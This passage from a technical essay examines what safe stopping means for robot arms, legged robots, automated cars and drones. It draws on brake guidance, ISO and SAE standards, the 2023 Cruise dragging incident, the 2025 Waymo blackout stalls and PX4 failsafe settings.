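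Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System* describes an important exception to the rule that a fault cuts the power. Before the robot turns off its motors, including during an emergency stop, it checks that its brakes have engaged. If it detects that they have not, the motors stay on and hold the arm still until an operator powers it off in a controlled way. Keeping the motors on is safer in this case because without power, the brakes would have to take the arm's weight.

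### Brakes that sag, slip or wear out

A robot arm can drop slightly after an emergency stop even when its brakes are working. In *E-Stop*, a thread on the Universal Robots forum, users attribute this to the design of the brakes. Each joint has a rotating part with several fingers, and the brake pushes a pin between them. The joint can still turn until a finger hits the pin, so the arm falls a short way before all six joints lock.

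Mecademic describes the brakes on its Meca500 robot arm as emergency brakes rather than locking brakes. If the upper arm and forearm are nearly horizontal, the arm will slowly fall even with the brakes on, especially with a heavy load. Before leaving the robot switched off for long, users should move it to a pose in which gravity puts little torque on the first three joints.

Brakes also weaken. Federico reports in an ABB forum post, *IRB2400/16 Joint falling after Deadman release*, that one joint of a robot fell 4 to 5 cm whenever the operator released the enabling switch, which a person must hold for the robot to move. The robot showed no error message. Another user replied that the brake was slipping. This is one user's report, but German accident insurers have published guidance on the problem.

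*Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), published by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, covers machine axes that could drop under their own weight. When such an axis is stopped, usually only the brake inside its motor holds it up. Wear or leaking oil can weaken the brake until the axis sinks or falls.

DGUV recommends that the machine test its own brake at least once every eight hours or once a shift, with the axis in a position where it can't hurt anyone. The brake must withstand 1.3 times the torque from the load. For the empty example link, that is 1.3 × 24.5 = 31.9 N·m. Gravity supplies 24.5 N·m when the link is horizontal, so the motor can test the brake by pushing the link downwards with another 7.4 N·m. A brake worn down to 30 N·m would still hold the link up but would fail the test.

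Passing this test doesn't prove that the brake can stop a moving axis. DGUV points out that brakes behave differently when holding a stationary load than when stopping a moving one, so an axis may take slightly longer to stop in an emergency even though its brake has passed. This is one reason DGUV prefers category 1, in which the motor stops the axis and the brake only has to hold it. The other reason is that category 0 relies on the brakes to stop the axis, so using it often gradually wears them out.

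If a brake test finds a fault, DGUV says that the axis should immediately move to a safe position, as far as it still can, and the machine should signal that it needs repair. If locked doors are keeping people out, the axis can stay where it is until someone asks to open them. The safe response to a weak brake is therefore to move the axis, because staying still would leave a heavy load hanging from a brake that might fail.

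A raised axis needs more protection when more of a person's body could be under it. DGUV accepts an ordinary holding brake without regular tests if the axis is parked in a safe position while people work nearby. If people can reach under the axis only with their arms, the brake needs regular tests. If a person may stand underneath it during production, DGUV asks for a backup such as a second brake or a mechanical counterweight. For maintenance work under a raised axis, the options include a support or a mechanical lock.

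### When stillness traps a person

Most of these measures are designed for cases where the arm's movement is the danger. If an arm has pinned someone against a table, keeping it still prolongs the injury.

Suppose the tip of the example link has come down on a person's hand. With the power off and no brake, someone could lift the tip with a force of about 25 newtons. With the brake closed, they would need another 60 newtons to make the brake slip. The brake protects people from a falling arm, but here it would more than triple the force needed to free the hand. On a large industrial robot, a person might not be able to move the joint at all.

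Mecademic considers the risk of lasting entrapment low on the Meca500 because a person can overpower its joints by hand. The free wrist joints also reduce this risk, although they cause the tool to sink. The manual tells users to force the brakes only in an emergency, since forcing them too often damages the robot.

Releasing the brakes properly is harder. On the Meca500, a person can release them only if the motors have power and the robot is deactivated, so the emergency stop must not be active. A bystander who has pressed the emergency stop button to help someone would have to undo the stop before releasing the brakes. If there is a light curtain, reaching through it triggers another stop that cuts the motors' power. Mecademic tells users to free an arm that is leaning against an obstacle by fitting a plug that bypasses the external safety connections, disconnecting the network cable,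 and holding down a button for three seconds while supporting the arm with the other hand. The company acknowledges that this procedure does not meet ISO 10218-1:2025, the current safety standard for industrial robots.

The Universal Robots arm has two functions that reduce the risk of trapping someone. One limits the torque of the wrist joints to prevent strong clamping. The other limits the force that the arm can exert. If the arm exceeds this limit, the ordinary controller moves it back to where it was, but the safety function guarantees only that the robot will stop.

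Engineers have long known about this problem. An earlier robot safety standard, ISO (1992), includes a clause titled "Provisions for emergency movement".

### What ISO 10218-1:2025 covers

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) replaced the 2011 edition of the standard for industrial robots. It has separate clauses on position holding, loss of power, monitored standstill, moving the robot without drive power, and emergency, protective and normal stops. In Europe, national standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards, according to CEN's *Robotics* (2025).

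CEN's edition also matches clauses to safety requirements in the European Union's Machinery Directive. It lists position holding under both power supply failure and uncontrolled movement, and the protective stop under "operational stop", the directive's term for a stop that leaves the actuators powered.

KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), which is based on the final drafts, describes new requirements for cases where a power failure and gravity together could make the arm move dangerously. Where safety depends on the arm staying in position, a safety function must check that it does. It must also be possible to lock or secure the robot with its power off.

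The revision also dropped the term "safety-rated monitored stop", which KAN calls "monitored safe stop". The function remains in the 2025 standard as monitored standstill. Earlier standards listed it among four safety functions for robots that share a workspace with people. KAN explains that it no longer belongs on that list because many other robots also need it to prevent unexpected starts.

The drafts also set out how reliable each function had to be, using performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, the emergency stop needed level c, down from level d in the 2011 edition. Protective stops, monitored standstill and checks on position holding needed level d.

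An emergency stop can be less reliable than a check on a robot that is already still. It works only if someone notices the danger and presses the button, and safety standards treat it as an addition to other protection. A person who walks up to a stationary robot with its motors on relies on the monitored standstill each time. Universal Robots puts the probability of a dangerous failure in each of its safety functions below 1.8 in ten million per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in 600 years of continuous use.

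ISO 10218-1 covers only industrial robots in workplaces where the public is excluded and everyone allowed near the robot is a working adult. It does not cover household robots or service robots in public places. A stop that is safe behind a fence may be unsuitable in a kitchen, where there may be no trained operator to reset the robot or free someone it has trapped.

### Choosing which parts to trust

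An engineer who follows these standards needs to know which stop is least likely to hurt someone and which parts have to work for it to succeed. The engineer doesn't have to decide which stop is closest to doing nothing.

| Stop | What must work while the arm is stopping | What must work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The circuit that cuts the power, and the brakes | The brakes |
| Category 1 | The controller, sensors, motors and power supply, then the circuit that cuts the power | The brakes |
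| Category 2 | The controller, sensors, motors and power supply | The same parts, plus the function that monitors the standstill |

Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, so it is useful when the controller may have failed, but it gives the designer the least control over where the arm ends up. Category 2 keeps the arm exactly where it stopped, but only while the whole system is working. Category 1 uses the controller briefly and then stops relying on it, so it suits many emergency stops on arms.

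Emergency stops do not give industrial robots a single null action. On the same Universal Robots arm, the right response may be to cut the power at once, to stop and then cut the power, or to keep the motors on because the brakes have failed. DGUV's guidance adds a case in which the machine should move. The right response depends on what has failed, where people are, and what is holding up the load.

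All three categories also depend on the arm's base staying in place. Brakes can lock the joints, but they can't stop the whole robot from falling over. Mecademic warns that the Meca500 may tip if it stands on its base without being fixed down, unless the arm is folded into its shipping position.

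## Legged robots that fall when power is cut

A base bolted to the floor keeps a robot arm from tipping over, but a legged robot's feet can tip or lift. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power usually makes it fall.

### Standing is a control task

A robot's centre of mass is the point at which its weight effectively acts. Its support polygon is the patch of floor inside a line drawn tightly around its feet. A robot at rest can stay upright if its centre of mass is above this patch. If the centre of mass moves outside the patch, the robot has to swing parts of its body to bring it back, or take a step to move the patch under it.

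An inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of a rod, shows how little time there is. Suppose the robot's weight is concentrated 1 m above its ankles, which is plausible for a robot 1.8 m tall, and the ankles are slack. A small lean then accelerates in proportion to its own size:

α = (g / h) θ

Here θ is the lean from the vertical, α is its acceleration, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Gravity pulls a hanging link back towards the bottom when something pushes it aside, but it pushes a standing body further over. If the body starts from rest at a lean of θ₀, its lean after t seconds is

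θ = θ₀ cosh(t / T), where T = √(h / g)

For a height of 1 m, T is 0.32 seconds. The cosh function starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially, with the lean doubling every 0.22 seconds. A lean of 1 degree becomes 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11 degrees after a second. The formula fails for large angles, but according to the full equation of motion, the body hits the floor after about 1.7 seconds.

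Careful positioning hardly helps, because starting a tenth of a degree from vertical instead of 1 degree delays the fall by only 0.7 seconds. A smaller robot with its centre of mass at half a metre falls even sooner, taking 1.2 seconds from 1 degree.

Ankle motors can stop a small lean. Current humanoid robots weigh 66 kg on average, according to the IEEE study group report *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). If such a robot's centre of mass is 5 cm in front of its ankles, the ankles must supply 32 N·m to hold it there. But if the toes reach only 10 cm in front of the ankles, a stronger motor would not help, because any torque above 65 N·m lifts the heels and tips the robot over its toes.

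Position hold keeps an arm up with only a little sag, but a legged robot can fall even when position hold works as designed. With the arm example's spring stiffness of 500 N·m/rad, the ankles would push back with 8.7 N·m for each degree of lean. Gravity pushes this robot over with 11.3 N·m for each degree, so it would fall.

A moving robot also has to deal with its momentum. Prather and Keller list the "instantaneous capture point", where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest, among the possible measures of stability. In the pendulum model, this point lies ahead of the centre of mass by the robot's speed multiplied by T, which is 16 cm at 0.5 m/s. If the toes reach only 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can't stop without another step.

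### Two legs, four legs and locked legs

Prather and Keller suggest classifying all robots by how they stay up, whether or not they look human:

- Level 0 robots are fixed to their surroundings.
- Level 1 robots move around but settle into a stable pose when switched off.
- Level 2 robots stay upright only through active control.
- Level 3 robots also balance actively, and can step or jump to change their support polygon.
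- Level 4 robots can also grip their surroundings as they move, for example by holding a handrail.

When a four-legged robot stands on all four feet, its centre of mass is usually well inside the support polygon. If its motors go slack, its legs fold and its body drops without necessarily tipping over. A body 40 cm above the floor would take at least 0.3 seconds to land and would hit the floor at up to 2.8 m/s. It could crush a hand, but the robot is unlikely to topple onto someone standing beside it. Toppling is more likely at a trot, when only two feet touch the floor at a time and the support polygon is a narrow strip.

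Locking the legs of a two-legged robot keeps its knees from buckling, but also prevents it from moving to keep its balance. If the 66 kg robot locks its joints with its centre of mass 10 cm behind its toes, a steady forward push of 65 newtons at the height of its centre of mass is enough to topple it. If the joints lock in mid-stride, it may fall without any push. Prather and Keller note that braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable on a humanoid.

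Sitting or going down on all fours is safer. With its centre of mass 40 cm above the floor and 30 cm from the edge of the support polygon, the same robot would withstand a push of about 490 newtons. Cutting the power would then change little. A low pose is the legged robot's equivalent of an arm's parking position, but the robot has to move into it before the power is cut.

### A safety standard still in draft

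ISO's proposal for a new standard describes a gap in the existing ones. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robot arms, does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to industrial workplaces.

The new standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have two legs, four legs or wheels.

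CD stands for committee draft. ISO lists the document at stage 30.20, which means consultation has begun, so its requirements may still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development started in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses.

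Prather and Keller call stability the main technical and safety barrier to using humanoids. They argue that designers can reduce the danger of a fall and assess what remains, but can't eliminate it. A robot arm doesn't have to balance when it stops, but Prather and Keller count the actions that keep a humanoid balanced as part of its safety system.

Reliability is harder to measure for humanoids than for robot arms. Universal Robots reports dangerous failures per hour for its arms, but that measure doesn't count a humanoid's fall on a wet floor or after a hard shove if every part is working. Prather and Keller therefore recommend measuring how often the robot succeeds at a specific task under specific conditions. One of their proposed tests deliberately destabilises the robot, then records whether it reaches a safe state, how long that takes and how hard it hits the floor.

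They acknowledge that nobody can test every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that passing a set of tests doesn't guarantee safety at work. They want the controller to respect limits on stability, for example by planning only movements the robot can recover from. Physical measures could include air bags, soft surfaces, a low centre of mass and overhead gantries in dangerous areas.

### What happens after the stop signal

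Prather and Keller also sketch levels for a robot's response to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. They offer these as examples for future committees. The last column of the table adds what each response depends on.

| Level | Response | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to every component goes off at once | The switch that cuts the power |
| 1 | Brakes take energy out of the robot's motion | The brakes, or motors acting as brakes |
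| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it | Power, joint sensors, motors and controller |
| 3 | The robot senses its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state | The same parts, plus cameras or other sensors and the planning software |
| 3-1 | The same, even after the main power source fails | The same parts, running on reserve power |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a collapse would endanger nobody | Nothing after the failure, but sensing and planning up to that moment |

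#### Damped collapse

The RBQ, a four-legged robot made by Rainbow Robotics, has two kinds of stop. Pressing the button on its rear puts all its joints into high damping, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*. The legs then resist movement but accept no torque or position commands, so the robot may sink to the floor. The Emergency button in the control app instead cuts power to all the motors.

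In Prather and Keller's scheme, the rear button would count as level 1 and the app's button as level 0. Damping can work without the software that keeps the robot balanced, but it needs working motor electronics, and a speed measurement if the electronics calculate the damping torque. A designer can avoid these requirements by connecting the motor's windings to each other, so that the turning motor brakes itself without outside power.

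Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. It also warns that the legs don't lock when the power is off, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope or on stairs. The emergency stop button is for real emergencies only, because the robot loses controlled stability each time it is pressed, and repeated use adds risk. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* tells the operator to restart the robot by releasing the button, then commanding a standing posture or putting the robot in its initial pose.

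Damping works better on a four-legged robot than on a two-legged one. It slows the buckling of a two-legged robot's knees, but once the centre of mass passes the toes, the body tips over the front edge of the feet, where no motor can resist the motion.

#### Kneeling and stepping to a stable stance

Agility Robotics moved away from simply cutting the power to stop Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller to protect people, but Digit would now also fall if communication with the controller failed.

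Agility then added a separate onboard safety computer that can step in if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which works even when communication fails. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that during this stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over.

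Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that Digit gets a set amount of time to reach a safe state. It might put down its load and get on all fours before it switches off. If it is walking, it may first need to take a step to bring its feet under its centre of mass. The power supply, joint sensors, motors and balance software must all keep working until the robot is down.

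These measures were not enough to let people work beside the robot, so Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. At a trade fair in March 2025, a Digit was moving boxes when it fell face first onto the concrete floor, MIT Technology Review reports.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) introduced Digit 5, a robot intended to work without barriers. The company uses "cooperatively safe" to mean that a person and the robot can share a space at a safe distance. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. The robot lowers itself before anything has gone wrong, so a later loss of power does less harm. But if its detector misses someone, the robot stays on its feet.

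#### Leaving room for a fall

The Chinese news report *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (智东西, 2026) lists Digit 5 at 129 kg and 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is 1 m up, a fall releases about 1,270 joules, roughly as much as a 25 kg sack dropped from 5 m. MIT Technology Review gave the 2025 version's weight as 65 kg, so Digit 5 would release about twice as much energy in a fall from the same height.

The simplest protection is to keep people out of reach. Prather and Keller give the example of a fall zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction it is moving. For Digit 5 standing still, this would be a circle of about 10 m². If a person came near, the robot would keep both feet on the floor and take a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

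A robot that kneels instead of falling needs a larger zone and a longer-range detector, because a person can keep approaching while it gets down. Suppose that Digit 5 takes 2 seconds to kneel while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.2 m in that time, so the robot has to start kneeling when the person is 5 m away if it is to finish with 1.8 m between them.

A fence or an empty floor protects people even if every computer on the robot fails. A zone that moves with the robot depends on sensors to detect people and software to choose the robot's pose until the moment of failure. In a crowded aisle, there may be no direction in which the robot can fall safely.

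#### Acting before an emergency

Safety behaviours for humanoids fall into three classes, according to how much they interrupt the task. Proactive behaviours adjust the task, for example by moving the next footstep away from an obstacle or slowing the hands near an unexpected object. A temporary override suspends the task while the robot steps aside, waits for someone to pass or reaches for extra support, and the robot then resumes by itself. A full override, such as a halt because the battery is nearly empty or a protective posture during an unavoidable fall, stops the task until a person restarts the robot.

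A robot arm usually responds to an approaching person by slowing down or stopping. For a humanoid, some of the safest responses involve moving more, and it has to keep its balance even when it stops.

### Cutting the power or trusting the controller

Aaron Prather, who leads the IEEE group, told MIT Technology Review that cutting a humanoid's power with a red button is likely to make it fall, which may be the greater danger.

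But people know what the red button does, engineers can test it thoroughly, and it works however badly the software has failed. A controlled descent, like a category 1 stop on an arm, risks leaving a faulty controller with power, but for longer, perhaps two seconds instead of half a second.

Suppose the balance controller still works in 95 of every 100 emergency stops, and the robot is standing on two legs each time. Cutting the power at once would cause about 100 falls. A controlled descent would cause about five, but during those five the motors would keep running until the time limit expired. Which option is better depends on how much more harm a faulty robot does with power than without it, and on the figure of 95, which nobody can establish properly yet. Prather and Keller point out that no standard tests exist for a safety function that keeps a robot balanced.

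A separate safety computer only partly reduces the robot's dependence on its main controller. It can detect a fault and cut the power after a fixed time. But to lower the robot gently when the main balance software has failed, it would need its own balance software, working motors and a reliable measurement of the robot's lean. Adding capabilities also makes it harder to show that the safety computer will work.

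Industry figures disagree less about the goal than about how to reach it. At a 2025 trade show, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red stop button (Tech Briefs, 2025). Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to designers. A four-legged robot could then sink in damping mode while a humanoid kneels, if both makers show that people nearby are safe enough.

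Existing standards often require that a stop introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller doubt that a humanoid in motion can always meet this requirement, because it may have to step or swing its limbs to reach a stable pose. On a staircase there may be nowhere to kneel, so the robot may have to keep climbing to the next landing before anyone can safely switch it off.

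## Cars and drones already in motion

A moving vehicle, like a humanoid on a staircase, may have to keep going to reach a place where it can stop safely. Momentum keeps a car moving when nobody is driving it, just as gravity makes a slack arm fall, and the car will eventually run off the road at a bend.

### One second in a bend

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) enters a bend with a radius of 500 m. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 1.8 m wide, which leaves a margin of 0.85 m on each side. If the wheels point straight ahead, the car's distance from the centre of the lane is approximately

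y = x² / (2R)

where x is the distance travelled and R is the radius of the bend. The car uses up its margin when x = √(2 × 500 × 0.85) = 29 m, which takes about one second.

When a car's controls freeze, the steering and accelerator stay where they were. A car whose controls freeze at the start of the bend leaves its lane after 29 m. If they freeze halfway round, the car follows the rest of the bend correctly, then leaves its lane on the opposite side about 29 m after the road straightens.

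If the driver lets go of the controls, the steering tends to straighten by itself and the car coasts. Air resistance and the tyres might slow it by only 0.4 m/s², so on a bend it would leave the lane at almost full speed. On a straight road it would roll for more than a kilometre.

Braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in five seconds, after 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m. But if the car brakes with its wheels straight, it leaves the lane after the same 29 m, still moving at 23 m/s, and comes to rest 5.6 m from the centre of the lane. This is why Lindner and colleagues expected a driving agent to crash if it takes no action. Even if the car steers correctly, it ends up stationary in a lane where other cars are travelling at 108 km/h.

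Pulling over gets the car out of other vehicles' way, but it takes longer than braking in the lane and requires sensors that can detect traffic beside and behind the car.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. This is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over and bring the car to this condition if necessary, while at level 4 the automated driving system must be able to do it alone.

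Under J3016, where the car should stop depends on what has failed and on the surroundings. The system may stop in its current path, leave the lane or drive back to its depot. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

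The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a procedure, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, for bringing a car to a standstill. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When the system can't continue, it alerts the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the manoeuvre starts no sooner than ten seconds after the alert, although a severe failure can trigger it at once.

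The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must stop wherever the risk is lowest, which could be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Once it has stopped, the system switches off and the car must not move again without manual input. The sequence resembles a category 1 stop on a robot arm, but it takes far longer.

At 30 m/s, the car covers 300 m during the ten seconds of warning and another 113 m while braking in its lane. Pulling over takes more road. The lane change normally can't start in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, and the system should keep the extra sideways acceleration below 1 m/s², so moving 3.5 m sideways takes at least 3.7 seconds. If the car kept its speed until it reached the shoulder and then braked, the manoeuvre would take about 315 m.

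ISO (2024) classifies these manoeuvres in a separate standard, which sets requirements and tests for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. Both stops end in the same place on a straight road, but only the in-lane stop would keep the car in its lane in the example bend.

#### Does any stop count?

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in a post for Stanford CIS (2022), asks whether stopping in a live traffic lane can be a minimal risk condition. If the term covers whatever state a system manages to reach, a system that can only brake in its lane would always succeed, and level 3 and level 4 would be the same.

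Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state that the driving system can reach with its present faults. The expected condition is the state that a working system would reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may only be able to stop in its lane, whereas a working system would have reached the shoulder. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, even if it reached its attainable condition. Smith acknowledges that it is hard to say which parts belong to the driving system and which to the rest of the vehicle.

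Regulators have not settled the question. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafting papers use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space.

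SAE pointed out a related gap two months before the vote, in a comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco because it moved when it should have stayed still. Carrier Management (2024) reports that a human-driven car in the next lane, about one car length ahead of the taxi, hit the woman first and threw her into the taxi's path.

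Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. The critical error came after the taxi hit her, when its software classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi therefore started to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

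Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over would have been a sensible response to an actual side impact, because it clears the lane. But no working system would drive to the shoulder with a person under the car, so by Smith's definition the expected condition here was a stop in the lane, which the taxi had reached before it started moving again.

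On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that after some collisions, such as hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". California had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

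A rule against moving after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave a car with a scraped door stopped in a fast lane. The software has to choose between staying still and moving, and it can choose correctly only if it has identified what the car hit.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

In San Francisco two years later, robotaxis caused trouble by standing still. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of the city, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

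Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

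Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes.

Stopping to ask a person is a reasonable fallback for one confused car, but it works much less well when the same event confuses hundreds at once. Kosoy's baseline of handing every decision to a human has the same weakness if many agents share a few humans.

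In a later post for Stanford CIS, Smith also points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

These cars may not have been in a minimal risk condition, since J3016 reserves the term for trips that can't or shouldn't continue. A car waiting for confirmation is still on its trip, although it looks the same to the driver behind it. Nine days before the power cut, SAE International published an industry taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped, the *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025).

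Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening. Smart Cities Dive reports that it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo then began updating its fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. It needed its cars to spend less time stopped at dark traffic lights, unlike Cruise, which had needed its cars to stay put more often after a collision.

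### Drones that hover, circle or fall

A drone can't pull over onto a shoulder as a car can, and it has to hold itself up as well as deal with its momentum. In PX4, a widely used autopilot, the owner's settings determine what the drone does when the radio link, the battery or the navigation fails. The main options in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from mildest to most severe, are as follows.

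| Option | Multicopter | Fixed-wing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carries on | Carries on |
| Hold | Hovers | Circles |
| Return | Flies back to its home position | Flies back, usually to a landing that the user has planned |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Lands |
| Disarm | Motors stop and it falls | Motors stop |
| Terminate | Controllers switch off and outputs go to preset values, which can open a parachute | The same, or the preset values can make it glide |

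The "None" option comes closest to a no-op in the software, but the aircraft keeps flying as if nothing were wrong. A drone that loses its radio link also keeps flying, following the last stick position until a timeout expires, so PX4 recommends a short timeout. At 10 m/s, a one-second timeout means 10 m of flight with frozen controls.

Most PX4 failsafes begin with a few seconds of hold, which gives a person time to notice and take over. Hovering, like position hold on an arm, requires working motors and sensors. A multicopter that loses its position estimate during an autonomous flight can't hover over a fixed spot. PX4 then tries to return, which requires a valid global position, and falls back to landing, which requires only a local one. If neither position estimate is available, the drone descends.

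The kill switch stops every motor at once. A multicopter 50 m up would then hit the ground after 3.2 seconds at 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. PX4 restarts the motors if the operator flips the switch back within five seconds, but this drone would crash before the five seconds are up.

#### Why a plane has to circle

A multicopter's rotors push air downwards even when the aircraft is stationary. A fixed wing produces lift only when it moves through the air. The lift is

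L = ½ ρ v² S C

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed through the air, S is the wing area, and C is a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Tilting the wing upwards raises C, but only to a maximum, beyond which the wing stalls and loses lift. The lowest speed at which the wing can carry a weight of mg is therefore √(2mg / (ρSC)), with C at its maximum.

For a 2 kg plane with a wing area of 0.4 m² and a maximum C of 1.2, this speed is 8.2 m/s. At any lower speed the plane sinks, unless its propeller is strong enough to lift it directly. If it flew at 12 m/s into a 12 m/s wind, it would stay above one spot on the ground, but its wing would still be moving through the air at 12 m/s.

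To stay near one place, the plane has to keep turning. At 12 m/s and a 30-degree bank, it flies a circle with a radius of v² / (g tan 30°) = 25 m. "Hold" for this plane therefore means constant motion, and it needs 50 m of clear air from one side of the circle to the other.

Another autopilot, ArduPilot, also makes planes circle by default when they briefly lose radio control. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, circling changes the plane's orientation, which may help it pick up the signal again.

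ArduPilot can also crash a plane deliberately. Its *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a termination setting that does this immediately and irreversibly. An owner might choose it because a plane that nobody controls could fly on until it reaches a town. A second processor on board can also terminate the flight if the main flight software crashes. PX4's termination function depends on the main autopilot. Its *Flight Termination Configuration* warns that the parachute or other safety device will not be triggered if the power fails or the autopilot crashes completely.

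### When a fallback is safe to use

Any of these responses can fail if it starts too late. A drone that begins to hold when it reaches a boundary will overshoot it. PX4 therefore offers a second boundary inside the first, where the drone can start holding. For a multicopter, the gap between the two boundaries must be at least its stopping distance, which is 24 m for a drone that flies at 12 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². For a fixed-wing aircraft, the gap must be at least the radius of its holding circle.

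The same reasoning applies to any fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the main one might lead to danger. A designer lists the states the machine must never enter, such as a collision. The fallback's safe set contains every state from which the fallback could take over immediately and keep the machine out of those forbidden states from then on. The fallback is acceptable only while the machine is in this set.

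#### The braking case

Consider a car with speed v and a free distance d to a stationary obstacle, whose fallback is to brake at a constant rate a. It stops after v / a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v / 2, so it travels v² / (2a). The car is in the safe set if

v² / (2a) ≤ d

A car moving at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. If only 40 m is free, it can be going no faster than 21.9 m/s when it starts to brake at that rate.

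Once the car is in this set, braking keeps it there. For every metre the car travels while braking, the free distance and the distance it still needs to stop both shrink by one metre, so the margin between them stays constant until the car is at rest.

A less capable fallback has a smaller safe set. If the car can only brake with its wheels straight, it has to stop within 29 m, the distance it takes to leave its lane in the example bend, so it has to enter the bend at 18.7 m/s (67 km/h) or less. Similarly, UN Regulation 157 allows a car to use a lane-keeping system above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

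#### Safety filters

A safety filter is a program that checks each command from the main controller before the machine carries it out. It predicts the state the command would lead to. If that state is in the fallback's safe set, the filter allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

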